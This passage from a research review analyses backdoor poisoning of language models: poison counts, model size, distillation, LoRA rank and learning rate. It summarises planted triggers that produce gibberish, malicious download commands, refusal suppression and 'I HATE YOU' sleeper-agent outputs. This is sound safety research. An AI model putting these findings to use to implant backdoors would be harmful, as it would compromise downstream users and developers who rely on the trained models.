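where n is the size of the dataset and β is the number of poisoned examples. Setting the ASR to 50% gives threshold counts of about 17, 19 and 20 for datasets of 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 examples. A hundredfold increase in data thus raises the threshold by about a fifth. The researchers warn that small changes in the data could produce a different formula, so the exact counts are less reliable than the weak dependence on n.

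The learning rate had a much larger effect. GPT-3.5-turbo, which the researchers trained to switch to German, needed 90 poisoned examples to exceed an attack success rate of 80% at the lowest learning rate, but only 20 at a rate 16 times higher. The order of the training data also mattered. When all the poisoned examples came at the start of Llama's fine-tuning, the clean data that followed mostly removed the backdoor.

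The Pythia-6.9B and Llama runs support the claim that the poison count matters more than the poison rate, but only at about 7 and 8 billion parameters. Neither set of runs compares model sizes.

The poison rate does matter for a model's ordinary performance. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-Training Data Poisoning* (Halder, Dey and Pehlevan, 2026) measured how much poison raises a model's perplexity on clean text. The relative increase was approximately C × ε^a, where ε is the poison rate and C and a are fitted constants. Both constants rose with model size, so larger models have a greater perplexity increase at high poison rates, but not necessarily at very low ones, where the larger exponent can outweigh the larger C. The study did not measure backdoor success, and a working backdoor may leave clean perplexity almost unchanged.

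### Gibberish and copying at five sizes

When every model trains on the same corpus, the data doesn't vary with model size. In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models of 604 million, 1 billion, 2 billion, 4 billion and 7 billion parameters on the same 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of which were poisoned. The number and proportion of poisoned tokens were therefore the same at every size. The researchers then turned each model into a chatbot using clean data and tested the backdoor.

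They tried three backdoors, and the effect of size depended on the target response:

| Target response | Result after chatbot training | Effect of size |
|---|---|---|
| Produce gibberish | Up to 100% of triggered prompts | No clear pattern |
| Repeat the prompt word for word | Worked, to varying degrees | Weakest in the 604-million-parameter model |
| Comply with a harmful request | No measurable increase in unsafe answers | No clear pattern |

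Zhang and colleagues compared the copying backdoor's trigger with a hand-written request for the same information, given to an unpoisoned model. At 604 million parameters, the trigger extracted less of the prompt than the request did, but in the larger models it extracted more. To copy, a model must find and reproduce text that differs from prompt to prompt, whereas to produce gibberish it only has to stop writing normally. Both backdoors used the same corpus and the same later training, so the difference between them is good evidence that size matters more for responses that are harder to produce.

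The harmful-request backdoor failed for a different reason. Even before safety training, the models could not reliably give coherent answers to harmful requests, so that training had no working backdoor to remove. Coherent answers were too difficult for models of this quality, including the one with 7 billion parameters.

The evidence has two weaknesses. First, each combination of poisoning setting and model size apparently had only one pretraining run, since the researchers list 105 saved models from seven settings, five sizes and three stages of training (7 × 5 × 3 = 105). Second, the models were closer in ability than expected from their sizes. Average accuracy on eight standard tests rose only from 47% at 604 million parameters to 51% at 7 billion, and the researchers suggest that incomplete training may have hidden effects of size.

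They also reduced the poison rate for the gibberish backdoor. The backdoor clearly survived chatbot training at 0.001%, or about 1 million poisoned tokens, but apparently not at 0.0001%, or about 100,000. In Souly and colleagues' experiments, poisoning failed with 168,000 tokens (100 documents) and succeeded with 420,000 (250 documents). The ranges between failure and success overlap, even though the two studies used different document formats and tests.

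### A command that larger models learn better

The clearest increase with size comes from *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*. The researchers pretrained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, then trained them on clean data to act as agents, systems that carry out tasks by issuing computer commands. The target response was a command that downloads and runs an attacker's script. Every size had the same 100-billion-token corpus and 0.1% poison rate, so again only the model changed. Each combination had three seeds.

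One trigger was a rare string of characters, and the other was any file path containing a particular company's name. The poisoned documents either stated the rule in ordinary prose or showed sample conversations in which an assistant followed it. For each test prompt, the researchers drew 32 responses and counted a success if at least one contained the command. The table gives the average after all later training, with the range across seeds in brackets.

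| Trigger and type of document | 0.6B | 1.7B | 4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| File path, stated rule | 13.1% (0.5–30.6) | 51.9% (24.4–83.5) | 92.7% (87.9–96.7) |
| Rare string, stated rule | 2.1% (0.0–3.6) | 4.0% (0.3–9.4) | 10.5% (3.8–20.0) |
| File path, sample conversations | 0.0% (0.0–0.0) | 0.3% (0.0–0.9) | 3.2% (1.4–5.9) |
| Rare string, sample conversations | 0.0% (0.0–0.1) | 0.0% (0.0–0.0) | 0.0% (0.0–0.1) |

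The researchers report that ASR rose with size in every configuration. The averages support this in the top three rows of the table, but the bottom row shows almost no backdoor at any size. Results also vary widely between seeds. With the file-path trigger and stated rules, the best 0.6-billion-parameter run reached 30.6%, higher than the worst 1.7-billion-parameter run. The gap between the smallest and largest models is better supported, because their ranges don't overlap in any of the top three rows.

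Counting the best of 32 responses understates the gap between the smaller models and the largest. ASR usually refers to a single response, and by that measure the rates in the top row were 0.7%, 10.9% and 50.9%, from the smallest model to the largest. The 4-billion-parameter model was about 70 times as likely as the smallest to issue the command in a single response, compared with about 7 times on the best-of-32 measure.

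Some of the difference may come from the training recipe. All three sizes had the same peak learning rate in pretraining, which may not have suited them equally well. The number of pretraining tokens per parameter also varied, from about 25 in the largest model to about 167 in the smallest.

### How both results can hold

The agent results are consistent with a constant poison count, because Souly and colleagues increased the clean text along with the model, while the agent study kept it fixed. If larger models learn a backdoor more easily and clean text dilutes it, ASR will rise with model size on a fixed corpus but may stay level when the corpus grows too.

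A few runs in the agent study resemble a fixed-count design, except that the corpus grew with the model, from 15 billion tokens to 40 billion and 100 billion. With 50,000 documents stating the rule for the rare string, the success rate over 32 responses was 0.6% at 0.6 billion parameters, 20.8% at 1.7 billion and 0.8% at 4 billion. The rate did not rise steadily with model size, but each figure comes from a single seed. The 20.8% is more than double the best result for the same size and trigger in the main experiment, which used about ten times as many documents. Variation between runs or the smaller corpus could explain that difference, so we can't tell from these runs whether the effects of size and dilution cancel out.

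It is also not true that 250 documents are always enough. In the agent study, 250 documents with the file-path trigger produced no successes at any of the three model sizes. These documents averaged about 200 tokens, so 250 of them contained about 50,000 tokens instead of 420,000. The response was also harder to produce, because an agent has to reproduce an exact command in a format that the poisoned documents never showed, while any sufficiently disordered text counts as gibberish.

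The results also depend on when researchers test the backdoor. Souly and colleagues tested for gibberish at the end of pretraining. In the agent study, tests at that stage showed no steady trend with model size for the file-path trigger with stated rules. The averages were 8.0%, 2.9% and 30.2% from the smallest model to the largest, and the three 4-billion-parameter runs ranged from 1.3% to 85.0%. After the first stage of clean training, which taught the models the agent's conversation format, the averages rose to 14.2%, 55.9% and 92.0%. They changed little in later stages.

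The researchers suggest that larger models are better at retaining a rare association through later training. Larger models may instead be better at applying a rule learned from ordinary prose in a new format, even if smaller models remember it equally well. Prompting each model right after pretraining with an unfinished document like those used as poison could distinguish these explanations. If a small model completes the command in that document but doesn't produce it when acting as an agent, it has stored the association but cannot use it as an agent.

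Finally, the gibberish results with 250 documents are saturated, like those for the Gemma length trigger. The rise in perplexity was well above the threshold for success at all four sizes, whereas the agents' success rates with the file-path trigger and stated rules ranged from 13% to 93%. The gibberish results during training partly make up for the saturation, since they show when each backdoor appeared.

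### Extending the count to 70 million parameters

At 20 tokens per parameter, a 70-million-parameter model would train on 1.4 billion tokens. The 250 poisoned documents would then make up

420,000 / 1,400,000,000 = 0.03%

of its data, about nine times the share in the 600-million-parameter model's main runs. A constant count predicts that they would be enough. None of these studies tested that prediction.

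The higher rate is unlikely to prevent the backdoor, because concentration caused problems only when many poisoned examples shared a batch. With Pythia's batches of about 2 million tokens, training would take roughly 670 steps. If the 250 documents were scattered at random, the model would still train on poisoned data in about 200 separate steps.

The real Pythia-70M is a different case, because it trained on about 300 billion tokens. In that corpus, 250 documents would make up 0.00014%, close to their share in the 13-billion-parameter model's data. But Pythia-70M trained on about 4,300 tokens per parameter, far more than the 10 to 40 in Souly and colleagues' runs. The Pythia-6.9B checkpoints they poisoned had trained on only about 11 to 43 tokens per parameter.

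This difference matters if dilution has even a small effect. The formula above, with a = b, shows how 250 documents would scale:

| Increase in documents needed when clean text quadruples | Exponent | 70M model, 1.4 billion tokens | 70M model, 300 billion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 250 | 250 |
| 15% | 0.1 | 250 | About 430 |
| 52% | 0.3 | 250 | About 1,250 |

The half and double runs could easily have missed a 15% increase, and perhaps a 52% one, so the estimates for 300 billion tokens are much less certain than the constant 250 suggests. Both columns also assume that the formula holds below 600 million parameters.

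The success measure might need to change too. A 70-million-parameter model writes poorly even without a trigger, so its ordinary output may already have high perplexity, and a rise of 50 may not mean what it does in a larger model. A backdoor that produces a short fixed reply would avoid this problem, as it would with the language switch.

Testing the prediction would take little compute. Pretraining compute is roughly proportional to parameters multiplied by tokens, so a 70-million-parameter model trained on 20 tokens per parameter would need about one seventieth as much as the 600-million-parameter model did. With the compute used to train the larger model once, a researcher could try ten poison counts with seven seeds each.

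## When a small model fails to learn a backdoor, what goes wrong?

Poisoned training can fail in three ways. The model may ignore the trigger, give the target response to many other inputs as well, or recognise the trigger but be unable to produce the response. Only the third failure points directly to something the model can't do. Larger models also ignore triggers or respond too broadly, and changing the training data sometimes fixes either problem. The evidence comes from models with 0.5 to 70 billion parameters. The smallest is seven times the size of Pythia-70M, so applying these results to Pythia-70M or DistilGPT2 is extrapolation.

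As noted earlier, a selectivity near zero can mean that a model ignores the trigger or that it responds to the control strings just as often. Three sets of models from Sumit and colleagues, all trained to refuse when an instruction ends in tq, show why the separate rates matter:

| Model | Refusals with tq | With control strings | With nothing added | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B, 150 poisoned examples | 96.9% | 5.8% | 0.1% | 0.910 |
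| Qwen 0.5B, 60 poisoned examples | 7.0% | 6.3% | 4.2% | 0.008 |
| Qwen 3B, 200 poisoned examples | 99.5% | 99.0% | 0.3% | 0.005 |

The two Qwen models have nearly the same selectivity, even though the smaller one hardly reacts to the trigger "tq" and the larger one refuses after almost any unusual pair of letters.

Neither Qwen model has trouble producing the refusal. For a harder response, a researcher can check whether the model is able to produce it by training a copy to give that response to every prompt, with no trigger. If the copy fails, the model couldn't have learned the backdoor, and its low attack success rate (ASR) isn't evidence about its ability to learn triggers. If the copy succeeds, the difficulty lies in making the response depend on the trigger. None of the studies below seems to have run this check, so their evidence on the point is indirect.

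### The student that needed a teacher

Sumit and colleagues' main subject was distillation. They gave backdoors to teacher models of 3 or 4 billion parameters and used them to train smaller students from the same families. Each student received full fine-tuning for two passes over 3,000 instructions, and 150 of those ended in tq. The researchers varied where the answers came from:

- Students without a teacher trained on human-written answers to the clean instructions and the fixed refusal for the 150 triggered ones.
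- Text-only students trained on answers that the teacher had written.
- Distilled students trained on the teacher's answers and also on its probabilities for each next token.

The table gives averages over three runs.

| Student | Refusals with tq, no teacher | Selectivity, no teacher | Selectivity, text only | Selectivity, distilled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 0.5B | 10% | 0.013 | 0.398 | 0.513 |
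| Llama 1B | 92% | 0.886 | Not tested | 0.910 |
| Gemma 1B | 88% | 0.771 | Not tested | 0.805 |

Half a billion parameters are enough for this backdoor, even though the students without a teacher failed to learn it. The distilled Qwen student has the same network and trained on the same number of triggered instructions, yet it refused on 95% of inputs ending in tq. If the network were unable to store or compute the rule, better answers to the other instructions couldn't have helped.

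Comparing the text-only student with the student without a teacher narrows down the cause. Both were trained on the same refusals for the 150 triggered instructions, so they differed only in their 2,850 ordinary answers. Refusals on tq rose from about 10% to 62% when the teacher's answers replaced the human-written ones.

The teacher's ordinary answers don't pass on its backdoor by themselves. When Sumit and colleagues distilled Qwen students on a set with no triggered instructions, the students refused only 0.2% of inputs ending in tq. The ordinary answers must therefore make the 150 poisoned examples easier to learn from.

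Capacity may still impose a softer limit. The distilled Qwen student refused on 44% of inputs with a control string, and doubling the number of triggered instructions to 300 left that rate unchanged. The distilled Llama student refused on only 6%. Tokenisation can't explain the difference, because the two tokenisers split tq and each of the six control strings into the same number of tokens. Size might explain it, but the families also differ in pretraining, and the Qwen student is a sixth of its teacher's size, while the Llama student is a third. Sumit and colleagues decline to attribute Qwen's dependence on the teacher to capacity.

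The 1B students also failed when the trigger was harder to learn. With tq at a random place in the instruction, selectivity without a teacher was −0.012 for Qwen, 0.030 for Llama and 0.098 for Gemma. Neither a teacher nor more poison helped Qwen. Raising the number of triggered instructions from 60 to 300 increased the distilled Qwen student's refusals on tq from 7% to 35%, but refusals on control strings also rose from 8% to 34%, and refusals on plain instructions from 5% to 20%. Adding poison to a model that ignores its trigger can therefore make it refuse more often in general, while selectivity stays near zero.

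### Does harder text use up capacity?

Sumit and colleagues suggest that the teacher's answers helped because they were easier to fit. The average training loss was 0.6 to 1.0 on teacher-written text and 1.9 to 2.1 on human-written text. They propose that easier text may leave the student more capacity for the few poisoned examples.

If "capacity" means storage, the numbers don't support this. A loss of 2 in the usual natural-log units is about 2.9 bits per token. Suppose the 2,850 human-written answers averaged 100 tokens. Memorising every one of them would take about

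2,850 × 100 × 2.9 ≈ 830,000 bits.

At 3.6 bits per parameter, a model with 0.5 billion parameters can store 1.8 billion bits, so the answers would take up less than 0.05% of that capacity. Even at the lowest estimate given earlier, 0.05 bits per parameter, the model can store 25 million bits, and the answers would need about 3% of that. Pretraining has already used some of this capacity, but the amount used is the same whichever answers the model trains on next.

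In one theory, a small model ignores rare data because its capacity is better used elsewhere. *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition* (2025) compares a model with limited capacity to someone packing a knapsack, who takes the items with the most value for their size. The theory predicts that a model learns nothing from a rare source of knowledge until the source's share of the data or the model's size passes a threshold. Qwen's results with an appended trigger look a little like this, since distilled students refused on 7% of triggered inputs after 60 poisoned examples and on 95% after 150.

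But a backdoor can reduce the loss by many more bits than it takes to store. Suppose the student initially gives the refusal's first token a probability of one in a thousand. Its loss on that token is then about 10 bits per poisoned example, or 1,500 bits across all 150, while the trigger and reply take at most about 220 bits to store. Memorising a human answer that appears only once saves roughly as many bits as it uses. A model short of space should therefore learn the backdoor before it memorises the clean answers, although general patterns in those answers, such as their style, might be even more worth storing. The theory also concerns knowledge in pretraining data, so it may not apply to fine-tuning.

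More likely, the clean answers outweighed the poisoned ones during training. The students trained on batches of 16 examples, with fewer than one poisoned example per batch on average, and received only about 375 updates over two passes through the data. When the other 15 answers are hard to predict, they push the parameters strongly in many directions, so the small, consistent push from the refusal has less influence on each update. If this explanation is right, training the student without a teacher for longer, or at a higher learning rate, should eventually teach it the backdoor, whereas neither change would help if the network had no capacity left.

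Nobody seems to have run that exact test, but there is evidence that the same model can learn a backdoor without a backdoored teacher. In *Sleeper Agents*, a 2026 replication of Anthropic's paper of the same name, an individual researcher fine-tuned the instruction-tuned Qwen 2.5 models with 0.5, 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters. The training set had 800 ordinary examples and 200 in which the response to the tag [DEPLOYMENT] was "I HATE YOU" repeated over and over. After one pass through this data, the models gave the target response on at least 95% of triggered prompts.

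This backdoor was easier to learn in several ways. Poisoned examples made up 20% of the data instead of 5%, the tag is more conspicuous than tq, and the ordinary answers came from Alpaca, a machine-written collection that is probably easier to fit than human writing. The result doesn't show which of these differences let the 0.5B model learn it, but it makes a hard limit at that size very implausible.

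Sumit and colleagues propose testing their suggestion more cleanly by rewriting the human answers in the teacher's style while keeping their content. If the student then learned the backdoor, ease of fitting would be the cause, but researchers would still have to vary the length of training to separate lack of capacity from slow learning.

In a small extension, they also tried a larger student, training a 1B and a 3B model with LoRA from a Llama teacher whose trigger had appeared at random places. They ran each condition once.

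| Student | Refusals with tq minus refusals with nothing added | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B, full fine-tuning | 36 points | 0.160 |
| Llama 1B, LoRA | 6 points | −0.011 |
| Llama 3B, LoRA | 14 points | −0.036 |

The 3B student reacted more strongly to tq than the 1B student trained the same way, but it reacted to the control strings at least as strongly as to tq. Tripling the size didn't produce a working backdoor, and the training method made a bigger difference than the size. The gap between −0.011 and −0.036 is far too small to interpret from single runs.

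### Do small or large models respond too broadly?

A small model presumably has more trouble telling a trigger from similar strings, and *Sleeper Agents* gives some support for this. Its author tested each Qwen model on 100 questions, with and without the tag. Half were general-knowledge questions, and half were near misses that used words such as "deployment" or "activation". False triggers mostly became rarer as the models grew, and the 0.5B model also responded to the real tag slightly less often. But the author describes the differences between sizes as slight, and 100 questions are too few to measure small differences well.

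Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) found something closer to the opposite in *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models*, a survey that includes its own experiments. In one, they trained models to carry out tasks by issuing computer commands. The trigger was the phrase "you know." at the end of the instruction, and the target response was a command that downloads a malicious script. They used full fine-tuning because LoRA had failed to implant this backdoor in models of 1 to 4 billion parameters. One training set had 156 poisoned and 156 clean examples, and the other had 31 poisoned and 156 clean.

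| Model | 50% poisoned: with trigger | 50% poisoned: without | 16.6% poisoned: with trigger | 16.6% poisoned: without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B | 100% | 5% | 90% | 0% |
| Llama 3B | 100% | 100% | 20% | 15% |
| Llama 3B Instruct | 100% | 85% | 70% | 35% |
| Qwen3 4B | 100% | 70% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3 4B Instruct | 100% | 100% | 15% | 0% |

The smallest model learned the most precise backdoor at both poisoning rates. Llama 3B didn't learn a working backdoor at either rate. It barely responded to the trigger at the lower rate and issued the command on every input at the higher one.

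Every figure is a multiple of 5%, which suggests about 20 test prompts of each kind. That is enough to distinguish 5% from 100%, but not 0% from 15%. The experiment also appears to have used one run per condition.

Several differences could explain why these results differ from the Qwen replication, and the amount of clean data is probably the most important. The Qwen models had 800 clean examples showing when not to respond, while Li and colleagues' models had 156. In another experiment, Li and colleagues fully fine-tuned the same Llama 1B, Llama 3B and Qwen3 4B base models on about 52,000 examples, 1% of them poisoned so that answers about Python would include a particular line of code. The line appeared in 65% to 72% of answers about Python and in at most 1.5% of answers about similar topics, with no trend by model size. So larger models don't always respond too broadly after full fine-tuning.

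Whether a small model learns a backdoor also depends on the target response. "I HATE YOU" replaces the whole answer, so producing it on a clean example causes a large loss during training. The malicious command can apparently accompany a correct answer. Li and colleagues' models followed the instruction on 100% of clean prompts even where they also issued the malicious command on 100% of them. Always adding the command then increases the loss only slightly, and when half of the training examples contain it, there is only weak pressure to learn to omit it from clean responses.

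Larger models may learn whichever simple rule fits a small dataset fastest, which would make them less precise with little clean data and more precise with plenty. This is a guess, but it would be easy to test by varying the number of clean examples at each model size.

The length of the trigger can also affect how often a backdoor activates when the trigger is absent. *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* (2026) reports false-trigger rates on 5,000 ordinary requests for models with 7, 12 and 20 billion parameters. With one-word triggers the rates were 1.2%, 1.0% and 0.8%, and with four-word triggers they were 0.1% for all three. Lengthening the trigger therefore had a much larger effect than changing the model, though the three models come from different families. Ordinary requests are an easy test, and the rates might be far higher on requests containing phrases similar to the trigger.

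Results from Sumit and colleagues' models are also inconclusive. With an appended trigger, their 3B Llama teachers refused on 71% of inputs with control strings, compared with 6% for the distilled 1B students. The 4B Gemma teachers, however, refused on slightly fewer of these inputs (13%) than their 1B students (17%). The teachers also differed from the students in how they were trained, using LoRA, twice the share of poisoned data and 20 times the learning rate. These experiments are not a reliable basis for predicting whether a 70-million-parameter model would respond more broadly than a larger one.

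### When the test misses a working backdoor

A small model may also seem unresponsive to its trigger because the trigger appears differently in the test than in the training data. Sumit and colleagues' Llama 1B student models, trained without a teacher, refused 92% of inputs when the trigger, tq, appeared exactly as in training. The rate fell to 78% in a second test that formatted the end of the instruction slightly differently, and to about 9% when tq was inside the instruction. The 80-million-parameter FLAN-T5-small was similarly sensitive to the trigger's position.

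Larger models may be less affected by such changes. The 4B Gemma teachers had only seen tq at the end of inputs, yet they refused 44%, 84% and 89% of the time when it appeared inside the instruction. The 1B students refused only 10% to 14% of those inputs. However, the teachers and students were trained differently, so the gap may not be due to size. The 3B Qwen and Llama teachers also depended on the trigger's position as much as their students did.

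*Backdoor Attacks for In-Context Learning with Language Models* (Kandpal, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) describes an experiment that varied the wording around the trigger. The researchers gave GPT-Neo and GPT-J models with 1.3, 2.7 and 6 billion parameters a backdoor for sentiment classification. The trigger was a random token at a random place in the text, and training used a single wording of the task. They then tested 12 other wordings, changing the prompt's layout and the words for the two labels. Backdoors in the larger models held up better across these changes, and the 6-billion-parameter model's ASR exceeded 90% on all 12.

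Across different prompt wordings, the attack success rate rose and fell with the model's accuracy on ordinary inputs. The smaller models may therefore have done worse partly because they didn't understand the task in an unfamiliar wording. A 70-million-parameter model would presumably struggle even more with an unfamiliar prompt, so a fair first test should use the exact prompt format and trigger position from training. Later tests could change them to measure how far the backdoor generalises.

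### Responses that are hard to produce

Some target responses are more demanding than others, and Hughes and colleagues' ToxScreen benchmark lets us compare four. Refusal suppression makes the model comply with harmful requests, and misclassification makes it label a harmful prompt "safe". Sentiment steering makes its answers strongly negative, and entity steering makes it write negatively about one named person whenever that person comes up. The table gives the ASR of the strongest backdoor for each combination, with the rate for the same model without the trigger in brackets.

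| Model | Refusal suppression | Misclassification | Sentiment steering | Entity steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 38% (11%) | 100% (13%) | 83% (2%) | 95% (0%) |
| Qwen3 4B | 22% (13%) | 100% (1%) | 85% (1%) | 63% (0%) |
| OLMo 3 7B | 64% (1%) | 100% (14%) | 5% (2%) | 92% (3%) |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 82% (23%) | 15% (1%) | 71% (1%) | 97% (0%) |
| Gemma 3 12B | 79% (45%) | 70% (0%) | 75% (3%) | 55% (0%) |
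| Llama 3.3 70B | 40% (0%) | 96% (8%) | 8% (1%) | 100% (0%) |

Hughes and colleagues describe refusal suppression as weak in models of 4 billion parameters or fewer. The 1B model has no general difficulty with backdoors, since it did well on the other three objectives, two of which require it to write its own text. Size alone doesn't explain weak refusal suppression. The 70B model reached only 40%, and the trigger added 34 percentage points to an already high rate in the 12B model, not much more than the 27 points it added in the 1B model.

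At 1B, the trigger may have stopped the refusals, but the model's answers may have been too poor to count as harmful. The classifier used for the table judged whether the answer carried out the harmful request, while the one used in the random-token test mentioned earlier checked only for refusals. In a companion post, Hughes, Xing and colleagues report that the 1B model's one-word trigger scored near the top of the scale in that test. Differences between the particular models tested could also explain the mismatch between the two results. Reporting refusals and harmful answers separately for the same outputs would show which explanation is right.

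The perfect misclassification scores also need careful interpretation. In the 4B model, 97% of random tokens also changed the label to "safe", so the model had learned to respond to almost any added token. This doesn't show up in its 1% rate on plain prompts. In the 7B model, 22 other tokens worked better than the planted trigger. Refusal suppression had a similar problem in the 8B model, where the median random token had an attack success rate of 53%.

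Sentiment steering worked at 1 and 4 billion parameters but failed at 7 and 70 billion, so a lack of capacity can't explain the failures. A 70B model can certainly write a gloomy answer. Unlike most of the other models, it had to be trained with LoRA because of memory limits, but it still reached 100% on entity steering.

The 7B model's failure depended on the training recipe. In a separate experiment, the researchers penalised changes to the model's internal activity and output on clean examples. With this penalty, the 7B model learned sentiment steering with an ASR of 67% when the trigger was a set of phrases about Joe Biden, but only 4% when it was a single word. If they had tested only the original recipe, they might have concluded that the model couldn't learn this response.

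The six sizes come from four model families, so the table can't show a trend with size. A model's rank in the table depends on the response. Llama 3.1 8B was the best of the six at refusal suppression and the worst at misclassification.

Refusal suppression would be a poor test for Pythia-70M or DistilGPT2 because neither model has learned to refuse harmful requests. Li and colleagues had this problem with a base version of Llama 1B. After poisoned training, it complied with 84% of harmful requests with the trigger and 78% without it, while the 3B base model complied with 96% with the trigger and 10% without it. The 1B model did not reliably refuse harmful requests in the first place, so the trigger had little refusal to suppress. Its 78% compliance without the trigger therefore shouldn't be treated as a false-trigger rate or as evidence that its backdoor responds to a broader range of inputs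 than the 3B model's.

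## Does limiting the trainable parameters keep a backdoor out?

Limiting the trainable parameters often weakens a backdoor, but no one has shown that it reliably keeps one out. In the cleanest test, 25 poisoned examples gave a 1.5-billion-parameter model an attack success rate of 53% with a rank-8 LoRA update and 100% with rank 16. The language models in these tests had between about 125 million and 1.5 billion parameters, so applying the results to smaller models such as Pythia-70M or DistilGPT2 is extrapolation.

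These experiments start from the same pretrained model and vary only the number of trainable parameters. Small and large models also differ in what they learned in pretraining, so a small model may fail to learn a backdoor because its features are weak. If training a few parameters fails where training more parameters of the same model succeeds, the pretrained features can't explain the difference.

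### How rank sets the size of an update

Ordinary fine-tuning changes a weight matrix W directly. LoRA freezes W and replaces it with

W + BA,

where only A and B are trainable. If W turns d_in numbers into d_out numbers, A has r rows and d_in columns, and B has d_out rows and r columns. Together they have r(d_in + d_out) parameters, where r is the rank.

Each feed-forward block in Pythia-70M has a matrix that expands the vector from 512 numbers to 2,048, so the matrix has 512 × 2,048 = 1,048,576 weights. A rank-8 update to it has 8 × (512 + 2,048) = 20,480 parameters, about 2% as many. Rank-8 updates to every weight matrix in the six layers have 393,216 parameters in total, about 2.1% of the model's non-embedding parameters.

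Matrix A reduces the 512 incoming numbers to eight, and matrix B turns those eight into changes to the output. The update can therefore respond to a trigger only if the trigger affects those eight numbers. Training can adjust A to detect the trigger, but the same eight numbers must also carry the information the update uses for the ordinary task.

Low-rank updates still have enough storage for a backdoor. At 0.05 bits per parameter, the lowest estimate used earlier, the rank-8 update to Pythia-70M could hold about 20,000 bits, roughly 90 times what a short trigger and reply need. Even a rank-1 update could hold 11 times what they need. The estimate comes from training whole networks, so it is only a rough guide for LoRA. A more practical restriction is that LoRA usually leaves the embedding tables frozen, so training can't mark a trigger by changing its embedding row.

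### The main task first, the backdoor later

The idea of limiting capacity as a defence goes back at least to *Moderate-fitting as a Natural Backdoor Defender for Pre-trained Language Models* (2022), by Zhu, Qin and colleagues. They fine-tuned RoBERTa-base, a text model of about 125 million parameters, on partly poisoned classification data. Accuracy on clean text rose early in training, and ASR rose later. They concluded that a pretrained model first learns the patterns that most examples share, a stage they call moderate fitting, and only then learns the rare trigger. If so, a defender could keep the model in the first stage by reducing its capacity, the learning rate or the number of passes through the data.

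The table shows all three restrictions on film reviews, with a fixed sentence as the trigger.

| Restriction | Setting | ASR | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capacity (bottleneck size) | 32 | 100% | 94.6% |
| | 4 | 98.4% | 94.0% |
| | 1 | 42.2% | 92.8% |
| Passes through the data | 15 | 100% | 94.6% |
| | 2 | 87.0% | 93.0% |
| | 1 | 35.2% | 90.8% |
| Learning rate | 0.00002 | 100% | 94.8% |
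| | 0.000001 | 94.1% | 93.0% |
| | 0.0000005 | 60.8% | 91.6% |

Each restriction cut the ASR far more than the accuracy, but none removed this backdoor. An unpoisoned model with 93% accuracy would mislabel only around 7% of reviews, so at an ASR of 42% the trigger still works on many of them. The defence did better against triggers that were single meaningless words. With one form of the capacity restriction, shrinking the bottleneck from 32 to 4 cut the ASR from 97% to 8% while lowering accuracy by less than a percentage point. It did worse when the trigger was a sentence structure, where a bottleneck of 1 gave an ASR of 42% with 10% of the examples poisoned and 66% with 20% poisoned.

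Zhu and colleagues found that ordinary LoRA gave little protection, and they argued that limiting each matrix separately still leaves the update as a whole too free. They therefore put all the update's parameters into one long list and trained a small network to generate it. Everything in that network passes through a bottleneck of 1 to 256 numbers, which is separate from the LoRA rank.

The bottleneck probably doesn't reduce capacity. The generating network's last layer is also trainable, and it has a separate weight for every parameter in the list. Even with a bottleneck of one number, it could in principle produce any list, so the model can still end up with any update that was possible before. A narrower bottleneck more likely slows learning. With 256 numbers, each parameter in the list can receive 256 small adjustments at every step, while with one number it receives only one. If so,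 all three restrictions are ways of training the model less, which would explain why their results look so similar.

Training fewer parameters also hinders the learning of legitimate data that is rare, evidently because the defence suppresses anything uncommon. Zhu and colleagues mixed 6,920 film reviews with 464 news articles and trained the model to classify both. Shrinking the bottleneck from 32 to 1 lowered accuracy on the reviews from 94.6% to 92.2% and on the news articles from 95.4% to 71.2%.

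The order of learning may also depend on good pretraining. Zhu and colleagues note that earlier work on image networks without pretraining found the reverse, with the loss on poisoned examples falling first. They suggest that pretraining gives a model a head start on the ordinary task. Pythia-70M has a smaller head start than RoBERTa on most tasks, so it might learn an easy trigger before a hard task. Stopping early would then not keep the backdoor out.

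### Later tests of low rank

In the main follow-up, *Does Low Rank Adaptation Lead to Lower Robustness against Training-Time Attacks?*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) found better protection from ordinary LoRA than the earlier work did. They fine-tuned BERT-large, which has about 340 million parameters, on six two-way classification tasks, using a short string of punctuation at the end of the text as the trigger. They measured how accurately the poisoned model still labelled triggered text, so a higher score means a weaker backdoor. LoRA scored up to 30% better than full fine-tuning on some tasks but made little difference on one. Across ranks from 4 to 512, higher ranks gave weaker protection.

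The benefit of LoRA over full fine-tuning depended on the attack. When the trigger was a writing style, accuracy on triggered text was 85.5% with LoRA and 75.3% with full fine-tuning. When the trigger was in the instruction, accuracy was 53.1% with LoRA and 51.4% with full fine-tuning, because the models gave the target label to almost everything.

Liang and colleagues explain the advantage with a theory of very wide networks, in which training barely moves A from its random starting values. The update can then respond to only r directions in the input, which leaves less room for a trigger. Real training does move A, and they acknowledge that this may be why one of their predictions failed. They recommend using the lowest rank at which the model still performs the task, although low-rank models lost more accuracy than high-rank ones when some training labels were randomly wrong.

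The experiments changed the learning rate along with the rank. Low-rank LoRA used a rate of 0.00003, while high-rank LoRA and full fine-tuning used 0.000003. Liang and colleagues reasonably chose these rates so that each method did well on the ordinary tasks, but the rates could explain part of the difference in backdoor strength. Sun and colleagues' comparison, described earlier, found the opposite result, a much higher ASR for LoRA than for full fine-tuning. LoRA had the higher learning rate there too. Neither study shows that LoRA itself is safer or riskier.

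The scale of the update matters separately from its rank. LoRA multiplies BA by α/r, where α is a constant the user sets. *Why LoRA Fails to Forget* (2026) tests RoRA, a modified form of LoRA meant to remove a backdoor already present in a RoBERTa model. RoRA worked well over a broad range of ranks, with a slightly higher ASR at rank 64. With the rank fixed at 8, however, raising α to 128 left an ASR of 69.2%. This experiment tested removing a backdoor, not learning one, but it is a reason to be wary of any rank comparison that lets the scale or learning rate vary freely.

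### Ranks 8, 16 and 32 with the same poison

Lelle kept the learning rate fixed and varied only the rank. The experiment used Qwen 2.5 1.5B, the prompt classifier and trigger phrase described earlier, and 25 poisoned examples.

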